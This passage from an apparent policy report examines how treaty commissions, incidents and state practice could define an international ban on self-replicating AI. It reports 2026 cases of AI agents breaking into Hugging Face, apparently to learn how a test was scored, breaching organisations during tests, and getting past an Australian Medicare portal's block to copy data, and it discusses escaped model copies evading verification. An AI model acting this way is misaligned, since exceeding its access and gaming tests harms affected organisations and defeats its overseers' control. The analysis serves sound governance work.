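On the same day, the American commissioner recorded further understandings in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978). Under one, phased-array radars used only as test instruments had to stay at the test ranges if their "potential" (average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres) exceeded three million. Under another, both sides would apply the definition from that day, without waiting for a legislature to ratify it.

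Both governments kept the text secret. In April 2000, more than 21 years later, the Congressional Research Service described it as still classified. Secrecy probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to defend its concessions at home. It also prevented outsiders from checking whether a test broke the rule.

### The reinterpretation of 1985

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop new missile defences, some of them based in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems. In October 1985 the administration announced that this ban covered only the technologies of 1972, which were interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On that reading, the United States could develop and test lasers and other new devices in space, but not deploy them.

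The argument relied on a statement the parties agreed in 1972, which provided that if either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", they would discuss specific limits on them in the commission. Supporters of the broad reading inferred that the treaty itself did not yet ban testing such systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the text was at best ambiguous and clearly treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. Opponents answered that the 1972 statement concerned only fixed, land-based systems, and that Article V banned all space-based ABM systems.

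Even under the broad reading, new technologies were a matter for the commission, but the administration announced its conclusion without first seeking Soviet agreement there, which it was very unlikely to get. The Soviet Union rejected the new reading, but the commission worked by consensus and could not overrule either party. The US Senate resisted more effectively. Sam Nunn, who chaired its Armed Services Committee, argued that senators had approved the treaty on the narrow reading, and Congress used its control of the budget to keep testing within that reading. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

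### Sorting missile defences by speed

Neither the treaty nor the 1978 statement drew a clear line between strategic missiles and the shorter-range "theatre" missiles used in regional wars. In 1972 the parties classified a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the Chinese missile could therefore fall under the treaty, even if it had almost no chance of stopping a modern Russian strategic missile.

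The United States proposed in late 1993 that the treaty should cover only defences that had shown in tests that they could hit a target faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reportedly peaked at about that speed, and modern strategic missiles at 7 or more. Russia wanted the line at 3 kilometres per second and a limit on the interceptor's speed too. The interceptor limit would have allowed the US Army's main project, with an interceptor speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second, but ruled out two Navy designs with speeds between 4 and 4.8.

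The commission could not break this deadlock. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke it with a compromise at Helsinki in March 1997, which the commission then turned into detailed texts. It finished negotiating them in August, at its 55th session, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and a White House fact sheet, *Second Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997), describes the rules for faster ones.

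| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum target range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors based in space | Always treated as faster | Banned |
| Compliance with the ABM Treaty | Automatic if tests stay within the limits | Each party judges its own systems |

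For the faster systems, the parties agreed to consult further in the commission. The meaning of this agreement was disputed before the statement on faster interceptors was in force. American officials said that the consultations gave Russia no veto, but some Russian observers thought that the United States could not deploy a faster system until both sides agreed that it complied.

The two 1997 statements clarifying which missile interceptors the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty covered, one for faster interceptors and one for slower ones, never entered into force. Both depended on a memorandum that named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors in the treaty. The Clinton administration considered the memorandum routine implementation, but many members of Congress considered it an amendment, and the Senate made the president promise to submit it for approval.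 He never did, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

The 1978 definition worked because it clarified a phrase without stopping either side from building something it badly wanted. The 1997 texts dealt with weapons programmes then under way, and many of their American opponents wanted to end the treaty. The commission drafted precisely both times, but that could not make up for the lack of political support in 1997.

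### Updating the chemical weapons lists

If the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) always required consensus, any one of its 193 member states could block every decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Convention's schedules list chemicals for inspectors to monitor. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the Convention's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

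In March 2018 someone used a Novichok, a nerve agent that appeared on no schedule, in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure nearby in June killed a woman. The attack already broke the general ban, as Chemistry World points out. Listing the Novichoks would let the OPCW monitor their use and the purchase of their ingredients. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records how it came about:

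1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals on 16 October 2018.
2. The OPCW's director-general sent members a technical evaluation in December.
3. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommended the change on 14 January 2019.
4. Members had 90 days to object. If they had all stayed silent, the change would have passed, but one state objected, which sent the proposal to the full Conference.
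5. The Conference adopted it on 27 November 2019. It took effect for every member on 7 June 2020.

Russia had made a rival proposal with five groups of chemicals. It dropped one group after talks with the three Western sponsors. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, reports that the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* says that Russia had at first opposed listing Novichoks and changed its position once others accepted its list. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because an objector could delay the change but a two-thirds majority could still adopt it.

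The process took almost 20 months, but would have taken about a year without an objection. That was fast enough for nerve agents that chemists had invented decades earlier.

### A definition by majority vote

The OPCW's next dispute concerned the permitted purposes. One of them is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which lets police use tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a chemical that acts on the central nervous system. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department said that 129 hostages died and that some countries used the law enforcement exemption to hide work on weapons.

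In 2008 Switzerland raised the use of central nervous system-acting chemicals for law enforcement with members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board found in 2018 that these chemicals are not riot control agents and can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, since the dose each person inhales is hard to control. In 2021 the Conference of the States Parties adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, which states that aerosolised use is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Because this understanding depends on current science, the Conference also asked the board to keep reviewing the evidence.

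Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* gives the vote as 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. The opponents argued that the decision had no basis in the Convention and was a de facto amendment that illegally bypassed the amendment procedure. Iran and Russia disassociated themselves from it. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS that the decision did not specify which of about 10,000 such chemicals it covered, and predicted that it would have no "political and practical" consequences. Many abstainers disliked the procedure more than the result. The State of Palestine (2021) said it abstained on principle and did not object to efforts to prohibit such use.

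The opponents had a point about procedure. Under *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a special Amendment Conference can consider an amendment, which needs the support of a majority of all parties and no votes against. The decision would have failed as an amendment because some parties voted against it and only 85 of the 193 supported it. As an ordinary decision, it needed only two-thirds of the votes for and against, and it got 89%.

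The opponents' case is weaker on substance. The Convention already required that the type of chemical fit the purpose, and a gas that can kill the hostages police are trying to save arguably doesn't. Still, that condition seems to require a judgment about each chemical and each use, which the decision replaced with a general rule. Russia voted against the decision, so in a dispute before the International Court of Justice it could use the argument that succeeded for Japan in the whaling case. The 85 supporters would find it much harder to deny that the reading applies to them.

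A narrow ruling can also seem to permit whatever it omits. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the decision but warned states not to conclude that other toxic chemicals, or other ways of delivering them, were acceptable as police weapons.

### When the parties dispute the facts

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 defined what it banned much more exactly than the ABM Treaty did. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before its fuel ran out. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia insisted that the missile could fly no further than 500 kilometres.

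Either party to the INF Treaty could call a meeting of its Special Verification Commission, according to Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016). The United States did so in 2016, for the commission's first session in 13 years, according to Reif's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (2016). Each side raised its complaints, but neither changed its position, and a meeting in December 2017 didn't resolve the dispute either.

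The commission might still have been useful. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that it work out procedures for American experts to examine the missile and estimate its range, for example from the size of its fuel tanks, without learning other secrets. In January 2019 Russia instead displayed the missile's canister and launcher in Moscow. American officials stayed away, saying a display could not prove how far the missile flew. The treaty ended that August.

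American intelligence had described how Russia could have used the treaty's own terms to hide the violation. The treaty allowed missiles not meant for ground launch to be tested from fixed launchers. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flew the same missile shorter distances from a mobile one, so each test looked legal by itself.

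Russia's counterclaims were better suited to a commission. One was that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, which was broad enough to make the claim at least arguable. The parties could have settled it with an agreed statement distinguishing drones from missiles. But neither government seems to have wanted to settle the smaller questions while the 9M729 remained in dispute.

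New START limited American and Russian strategic weapons from 2011. If either side thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could bring the weapon to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia was developing one, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed a session planned for Cairo in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

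No session had taken place by the time the treaty expired in February 2026, so for more than four years the parties had no working forum for deciding whether the treaty covered a new weapon. Their silence on such questions does not show that they agreed, because one side was refusing to discuss them. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's warhead limit, but with inspections stopped, the United States had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to check.

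### Consensus or a vote

A consensus text has the support of the states whose conduct matters most, so they can hardly claim later that others imposed it. But a party can block the commission from acting or stop attending. The ABM and INF commissions could not act against the United States in 1985 or Russia in 2016.

A commission can make decisions by vote, but the outvoted states may withhold cooperation. In 2018, OPCW members voted to create a team that would identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and China objected to paying for the team, so the OPCW had to put its budget to a vote in 2019, and members approved it by 106 to 19. Syria called the decision to create the team illegitimate and refused its coordinator a visa. The team carried on without access to the country.

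The schedule procedure combines tacit acceptance with a vote if a state objects. It works for lists because adding a chemical affects where inspectors look without changing what the treaty bans. States would probably not accept the same procedure for defining a weapon that one of them had already built.

### An agreed statement on the example clause

Suppose that the United States and China adopt the self-replication clause and set up a commission on the ABM model. After a few years it might produce an invented agreed statement like this:

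> 1. A system has replicated itself if it has caused a working copy of itself to run, even briefly, on a computer that its developer does not control.
> 2. Starting more instances on servers that the developer has declared is not replication.
> 3. A test in a sealed environment is not replication if the party has notified the commission of the site.
> 4. If systems become able to continue their work by passing instructions and memory to another developer's model, the parties will discuss in the commission how the clause applies.
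> 5. The parties will apply this statement from today.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 should be easy to agree on. Paragraph 4 copies the 1978 treatment of interceptors that needed no radar. In it, the drafters acknowledge a case they can't yet settle, but until they do, each government will decide for itself whether handing a task to another company's model breaks the ban. With AI, this gap could appear within months, since agents already hand work to one another.

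The commission would need technical staff to determine whether a copy "works". Two government delegations could bring their own experts, as they did in the ABM commission, but each side would suspect the other's measurements. The OPCW's advisory board gave states a shared scientific finding, which several cited when voting in 2021. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, which borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, would also have a technical body.

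An AI commission would have to protect secrets. Someone has to compare two models to decide whether one on a foreign server is a copy, and a developer won't hand its weights to a rival government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe ways to make such checks confidentially, including security features in AI chips and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They find plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

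Baker and colleagues' methods address rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. An escaped copy of a model might run on a handful of chips, so these methods could miss it. The commission might then face a dispute like the one over the 9M729 missile, with one side alleging an escape and the other denying it. Baker and colleagues also say that working out which technical rules achieve a policy's aims is separate work that remains to be done. An AI commission would have to do much of that work.

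A commission on AI red lines would have to publish its definitions. The armed forces that tested ABM radars could read a classified rule, but private companies train most of the leading AI models, and they can't follow a definition they aren't allowed to see. The commission could still keep its discussions and evidence private, and publish each agreed statement on the day it takes effect.

Finally, the commission would need the power to update technical details without sending each change to national legislatures. The treaty could list the details the commission may change, such as the tests for a working copy or the rules for declaring servers, and require an amendment to change the ban itself. The 1997 agreements suggest that the treaty should set this boundary from the start. Otherwise a legislature that dislikes an update can call it an amendment, and the parties may have no definition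 in force while they argue over whether it is one.

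## How incidents and state practice fix the meaning of new law

Governments have to respond when an AI system does something alarming, even if no treaty covers it or the commission that should interpret the treaty is deadlocked. Some protest, some claim compensation or pass laws, and many say nothing. A consistent pattern of responses can show how the parties to a treaty understand it or, where no treaty exists, form customary international law, which can bind states without their signature.

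### How custom forms

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) sets out how to recognise a rule of custom. The UN General Assembly took note of the 16 conclusions in its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2019), which did not make them binding.

A general practice becomes customary law only if states also accept it as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, means that states follow the practice because they believe the law requires or permits it. Governments all over the world roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this is not customary law because no government thinks the law requires it.

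The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal. The practice of the states most directly involved is particularly important, as that of coastal states is for the law of the sea. For a ban on self-replication, these would presumably include the states where leading developers train their models and the states whose computers the copies reach. No minimum time is required, but the Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom".

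Prohibitions are harder to prove than permissions because states obey them by doing nothing. If no state ever lets an AI system replicate itself, governments may believe that the law forbids this, or they may have no use for such a system. The United Nations commentary says that cases about prohibitions usually depend on whether states accept that the law requires the inaction.

Silence can also count as acceptance, but only if a state knew about the conduct, had time to respond, and had a reason to, such as harm to its interests. A state can exempt itself from an emerging rule by clearly telling other states that it objects while the rule is still forming, and by maintaining that objection. A first objection made after the rule exists comes too late. President Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026 would probably not exempt the United States from a customary ban on self-replicating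 AI, because he objected to international control of AI and did not say whether self-replicating systems are acceptable.

Companies' conduct does not count as state practice. If every AI developer adopted the same policy against self-replication, the policies might prompt governments to act, but they would not create a rule of customary international law. Government advice to companies does count, provided other states know of it. For example, a ministry would contribute to state practice by advising developers that extra instances of a model on their own servers were harmless.

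### Sputnik and the right to pass overhead

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which passed over most of the world's countries without their permission. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation gave each state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but states had not agreed how high that airspace extended. No government protested that Sputnik had violated its airspace.

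Governments' silence about Sputnik was significant because they knew about the satellite and did protest about aircraft. When an American U-2 spy plane crossed Soviet territory in 1960, the Soviet Union shot it down and protested loudly. The United States had a particular reason not to object to Sputnik, since it was planning satellites to photograph the Soviet Union and wanted them to pass freely. Within days of the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told President Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally helped the United States.

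Each later launch repeated the precedent. In 1961 the General Assembly declared outer space free for all states to explore and use, and the Outer Space Treaty wrote this into binding law in 1967. In 1969 Judge Manfred Lachs of the International Court of Justice used freedom of movement in space as an example of how quickly customary law can form.

Sputnik was an unusually easy first case. It was a metal ball with a radio transmitter, launched during an international year of scientific research, and it could do nothing to the countries below. The right to orbit over other countries that grew out of it also covers spy satellites. The Soviet Union tried to ban these in 1962 but gave up the following year, by which time it was flying its own. In 1976 several equatorial states claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory, and other states ignored them.

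States agree that a satellite in orbit may pass over their territory, but their practice has still not produced an agreed altitude at which airspace ends and space begins. State practice after a first AI incident could likewise settle whether one clear case is lawful without settling where the definition's boundary lies.

### The *Caroline* and self-defence

In December 1837, rebels against the government of Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, held an island in the Niagara River, and the American steamer *Caroline* supplied them. On the night of 29 December, militiamen under a Royal Navy officer crossed to the American side and seized the ship at its mooring. They killed an American, set the ship on fire and cast it adrift, according to the encyclopedia entry *Caroline Affair*. Brock University Library's *The Caroline Affair* reproduces an early newspaper report that greatly exaggerated the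 number of deaths.

*The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that the American secretary of state, John Forsyth, called the raid an "outrage" and demanded an explanation, while the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada called it a necessary measure of self-defence. London ignored the American protest. The affair might have faded away if New York had not arrested McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, in 1840 for the killing. Britain then took responsibility for the raid and demanded his release, so the United States had to say what would have made the raid lawful.

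In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the new secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it. The two men settled the dispute in letters they exchanged alongside that year's Webster–Ashburton Treaty, though *Caroline Affair* credits the treaty itself.

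Lawyers and governments have repeated Webster's words ever since. The Nuremberg tribunal used them in 1946 to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway in self-defence, and states quoted them in 1981 when they condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor. But no treaty contains them. The UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states still disagree about whether this ever permits a state to strike first.

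Some of the trouble with the *Caroline* formula comes from the case that produced it. Webster was arguing for the injured side, so he had good reason to set a test that Britain would struggle to meet. The raid had little to do with an imminent attack by another state, since the *Caroline* was a private ship supplying a rebellion already under way. Yet governments today mostly invoke the formula when they argue about whether a state may attack another to forestall an attack. In 1837 states could also lawfully go to war for almost any reason, so much less depended on the formula than does now.

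### Trail Smelter and harm across borders

A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about 11 kilometres from the American border, sent sulphur dioxide down a river valley into Washington State and damaged farms and forests there. In 1935 the United States and Canada agreed to put the matter to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006) reprints their two awards.

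The first Trail Smelter award, in 1938, gave the United States $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to the summary on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. The second, in 1941, dealt with the future. It held that a state must neither cause nor allow fumes from its own land to injure another state, if the harm is serious and the evidence for it is clear and convincing. The arbitrators also set detailed limits on the smelter's emissions, which never mattered outside Trail, but their general statement became one of the best known in international law.

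The International Court of Justice reached a related conclusion in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In 1972 the Stockholm Declaration extended the duty to environmental damage of every kind. The Court confirmed in 1996 that the duty was part of international law.

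Several circumstances made the case easier than most. Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage, so nobody had to argue about whether a state is responsible for a private company's actions. The extract in *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* shows that the agreement also required the arbitrators to apply American law and practice alongside international law. They found no international case on air pollution, so they relied mostly on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states, which, unlike most neighbouring countries, have a common court that can enforce its decisions.

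Fumes also have a visible source, a known route and victims whose losses an expert can price. The threshold of serious, clearly proven injury suits such damage, but it suits a stolen file or copied model weights much less well, because the damage may appear years later, if at all.

### Cosmos 954 and the price of a satellite crash

On 24 January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada's Northwest Territories. UPI (1981) put the cost of the search for radioactive debris at more than $13.5 million. A 1972 convention already required a state that launches a satellite to pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault.

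The convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. The debris fell on nearly empty land and apparently hurt no one, so Canada's claim was mostly for the cost of finding and removing it. It was debatable whether this cost counted as "damage". Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use. According to *After the Fall*, it claimed only the extra costs of the operation, leaving out the wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. The claim came to about C$6 million.

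After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. The protocol, which JAXA, the Japanese space agency, publishes together with the Canadian claim, does not settle whether the convention applied or whether cleanup is a form of damage. The text in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* describes the payment only as "full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the crash.

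The General Assembly gave part of an answer in 1992, when its principles on nuclear power in space said that compensation should include the cost of searching for and clearing up debris. The principles are not binding and cover only satellites with nuclear power sources. If Cosmos 954 had fallen on a town, states would have had more reason to argue about deaths and illnesses, and the settlement might have given later claimants much more guidance.

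### When an incident hardens into a definition

These cases suggest that an incident is likely to define a rule when:

1. the states involved agree on what happened;
2. somebody with authority puts the rule into a short formula;
3. others repeat the formula in later disputes;
4. no state with a large stake in the question keeps objecting;
5. a later text adopts the formula.

| Incident | Who supplied the formula | Objections | Later text | Delay |
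|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | General Assembly, 1961 | Soviet Union on spy satellites, dropped in 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 10 years |
| *Caroline*, 1837 | Webster, 1841 | Continuing dispute over striking first | None | – |
| Trail Smelter, second award, 1941 | The arbitrators | None that lasted | Stockholm Declaration, 1972 | 31 years |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Nobody in the settlement | Soviet Union never expressly accepted liability | UN principles on nuclear power in space, 1992 | 14 years |

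Sputnik and Trail Smelter meet all five conditions, and states treat the rules that came from them as settled. The *Caroline* formula has survived without a treaty because people kept repeating it, but they still disagree about what it permits. Cosmos 954 is well known among space lawyers but has settled very little law.

Four famous incidents are a small sample, and most incidents create no law. The closest comparison for AI may be Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010. No state admitted to making it, and Iran does not seem to have formally claimed that it was an armed attack. Lawyers have written at length about whether it was one, but they have very little state practice to draw on.

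### What people called the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. The title of OpenAI's own report calls it an "incident". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* describes it as a breach of Hugging Face's production systems, the ones its customers use.

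Both companies are American, so the attack was largely a domestic matter, and so were the official reactions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Whatever it finds, an inquiry by one senator does not express a view of international law. Other governments had little reason to protest an attack on an American company, so their silence is not evidence that they think such attacks are lawful.

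Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests that began in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company blamed misconfigured evaluations. On this account, the models did what the test asked but had the wrong targets. A prohibition that depended on the developer's intent might not cover this, even though malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

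The third case involved a foreign government. In mid-June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked it from some data. The agent got in anyway and copied unpublished statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). OpenAI noticed on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws.

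The Australian government described the incident in several ways. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of "unauthorised access" and called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", but also that the impact was "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). A later government press release referred to "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

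OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It found the access during a review of what it called "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer wants. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised in late September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent more attacks.

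### Whether anyone called it illegal

Marles came closest when he said that the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and ITPro adds that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. But he was talking about Australian criminal law and did not say whether it had been broken. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but this seems to be the reporter's conclusion, not a court's finding.

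These reports don't mention any Australian minister accusing the United States, or anyone else, of breaching international law. Albanese took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A legal claim against the United States would have been weak in any case. Under the Trail Smelter formula, Australia would have needed to show serious injury, but its deputy prime minister had called the impact minor. Under the 1949 ruling, it would also have needed to show that the American government knew about the agent, which seems unlikely because OpenAI says it didn't know itself until August.

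Australia responded mainly by planning new law. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. These included considering a requirement that companies report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a set time, and options for making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. He also promised a bill in 2027 and a regulator able to impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

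National legislation counts as state practice, and it is also evidence of acceptance as law if the government says that international law requires it. Albanese instead said that the law needed to get ahead of a fast-changing world and, in some cases, catch up with it. A government that says its law must catch up suggests that the conduct may not yet be illegal, at least under its own law.

### How far the incidents have hardened

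The Hugging Face attack has the best-established facts of the three events. METR and OpenAI both published reports, so anyone citing the case can say fairly precisely what the agents did. The Australian record is poorer. The government released the review's recommendations but withheld its findings. Marles said that contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", while Infobae reports that OpenAI had notified the state of New South Wales of another case of improper access. The two accounts may describe different events, or Marles may have spoken too early.

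Nobody has supplied a definition. "Rogue agent" is a newspaper phrase, and "unauthorised access" already has a meaning in laws about human hackers. Infobae points out that the Australian announcement does not define what counts as a model getting out of control. The recommendations do adopt the word "misaligned", which OpenAI had used in September. AI researchers have used the word for years, so Australia need not have taken it from OpenAI, but a term that companies apply to their own products may now enter a statute. Australian courts would then have to decide whose intentions an agent must depart from to be misaligned.

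The White House accord leaves open whose intent the word "unintended" refers to. OpenAI signed the accord five days after saying that its models in Australia had done something the company did not intend. If others quote that statement to interpret the accord, "unintended" will come to mean unintended by the developer. An agent that a user deliberately sends to break into a database would then be a harder case than it should be.

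Repeated incidents and objections to them look more promising as the basis for a future rule. AI agents carried out intrusions several times in a few months, and no government has publicly defended these intrusions. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and admitted that reporting was then at their discretion. But a company's apology is not state practice, and governments that use AI for espionage have good reason to avoid any wording that would cover their own systems. They are the most likely to object to a general ban, and they may prefer to do so by saying nothing about the law.

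The chance details of the Australian case are already shaping the proposals that have come out of it. The stolen data was not personal and the portal was old, so the intrusion did little harm. Ministers were angriest about hearing of it 30 days after OpenAI noticed and nearly three months after it happened. The proposals therefore emphasize prompt reporting. If the agent had deleted patients' records, the government would probably be drafting a prohibition that defined much more clearly what an agent must never do.

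### The example clause after a first incident

Suppose no treaty exists, and a company in State A is testing an AI system that copies its weights to a rented server in State B. State B shuts the server down within an hour. It could then react in several ways, each of which would set a different precedent.

If State B asks the company for an apology and a faster warning next time, later interpreters will learn that it wanted notice. They may also infer that it saw nothing unlawful in the copying, since it knew what had happened and had reason to object. If State B accepts money "in full and final settlement", as Canada did, they will learn hardly anything. If it tells State A that international law forbids letting an AI system replicate itself on foreign computers without explicit human authorisation, other states can repeat or reject that claim.

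That sentence would still reflect the facts of the first case. The system in that case moved its weights and crossed a border, so a literal reader could exclude a system that stays in its own country or hands its instructions and memory to another company's model. The Trail Smelter formula had the same fault because it covered only fumes, and states took 31 years to widen it. AI developers could change how their systems run many times in that period.

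State B could reduce the problem by saying which features of the case mattered to it. It might say that it objects to any unauthorised copy that the system's developer cannot stop, however the system made it, and that the foreign server was incidental. It could also ask State A to sign a joint account of the facts, so that nobody could later dispute whether the copy had worked. State A might agree more readily if the document did not also ask it to accept liability.

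Other states would then have to respond. The twenty that proposed an international AI institution in September 2026 could meet after the first unauthorised replication and adopt State B's wording within weeks. The wording would still not be custom, because a resolution cannot create custom by itself, and the states with the leading developers might not support it. If China and the United States both kept objecting, there might be no general rule. If only one did, other states could claim that a rule existed but did not bind the objector because of its objections.

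## Developers' first threshold decisions as precedents

Companies cannot create customary law, but lawmakers and negotiators can later adopt their wording. Several leading AI developers have published safety policies that describe dangerous levels of capability. Since May 2025, these developers have had to decide whether their own models had reached those levels.

### How a company safety policy works

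Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Sixteen developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and more companies then wrote policies of their own. Most work like this:

1. The company describes a capability level, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon.
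2. Its staff and outside experts test each new model, often in a version that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.
3. The company decides whether the model has reached the level.
4. If it has, the company adds safeguards before releasing the model. At the highest levels it must add them during development too.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

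When a model reaches a threshold, the developer breaks its promise only if it goes ahead without the safeguards. A threshold decision can therefore help define a danger without showing that anyone considers it forbidden.

### The first determinations

| Date | Model | Level | Ability that defines the level | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
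| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's High, biology | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, cyber | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's CB-1 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Probably reached |
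| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Reached |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic described its evidence on Claude Opus 4 in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave participants with only the internet an average score of 25% and those with Claude 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk.

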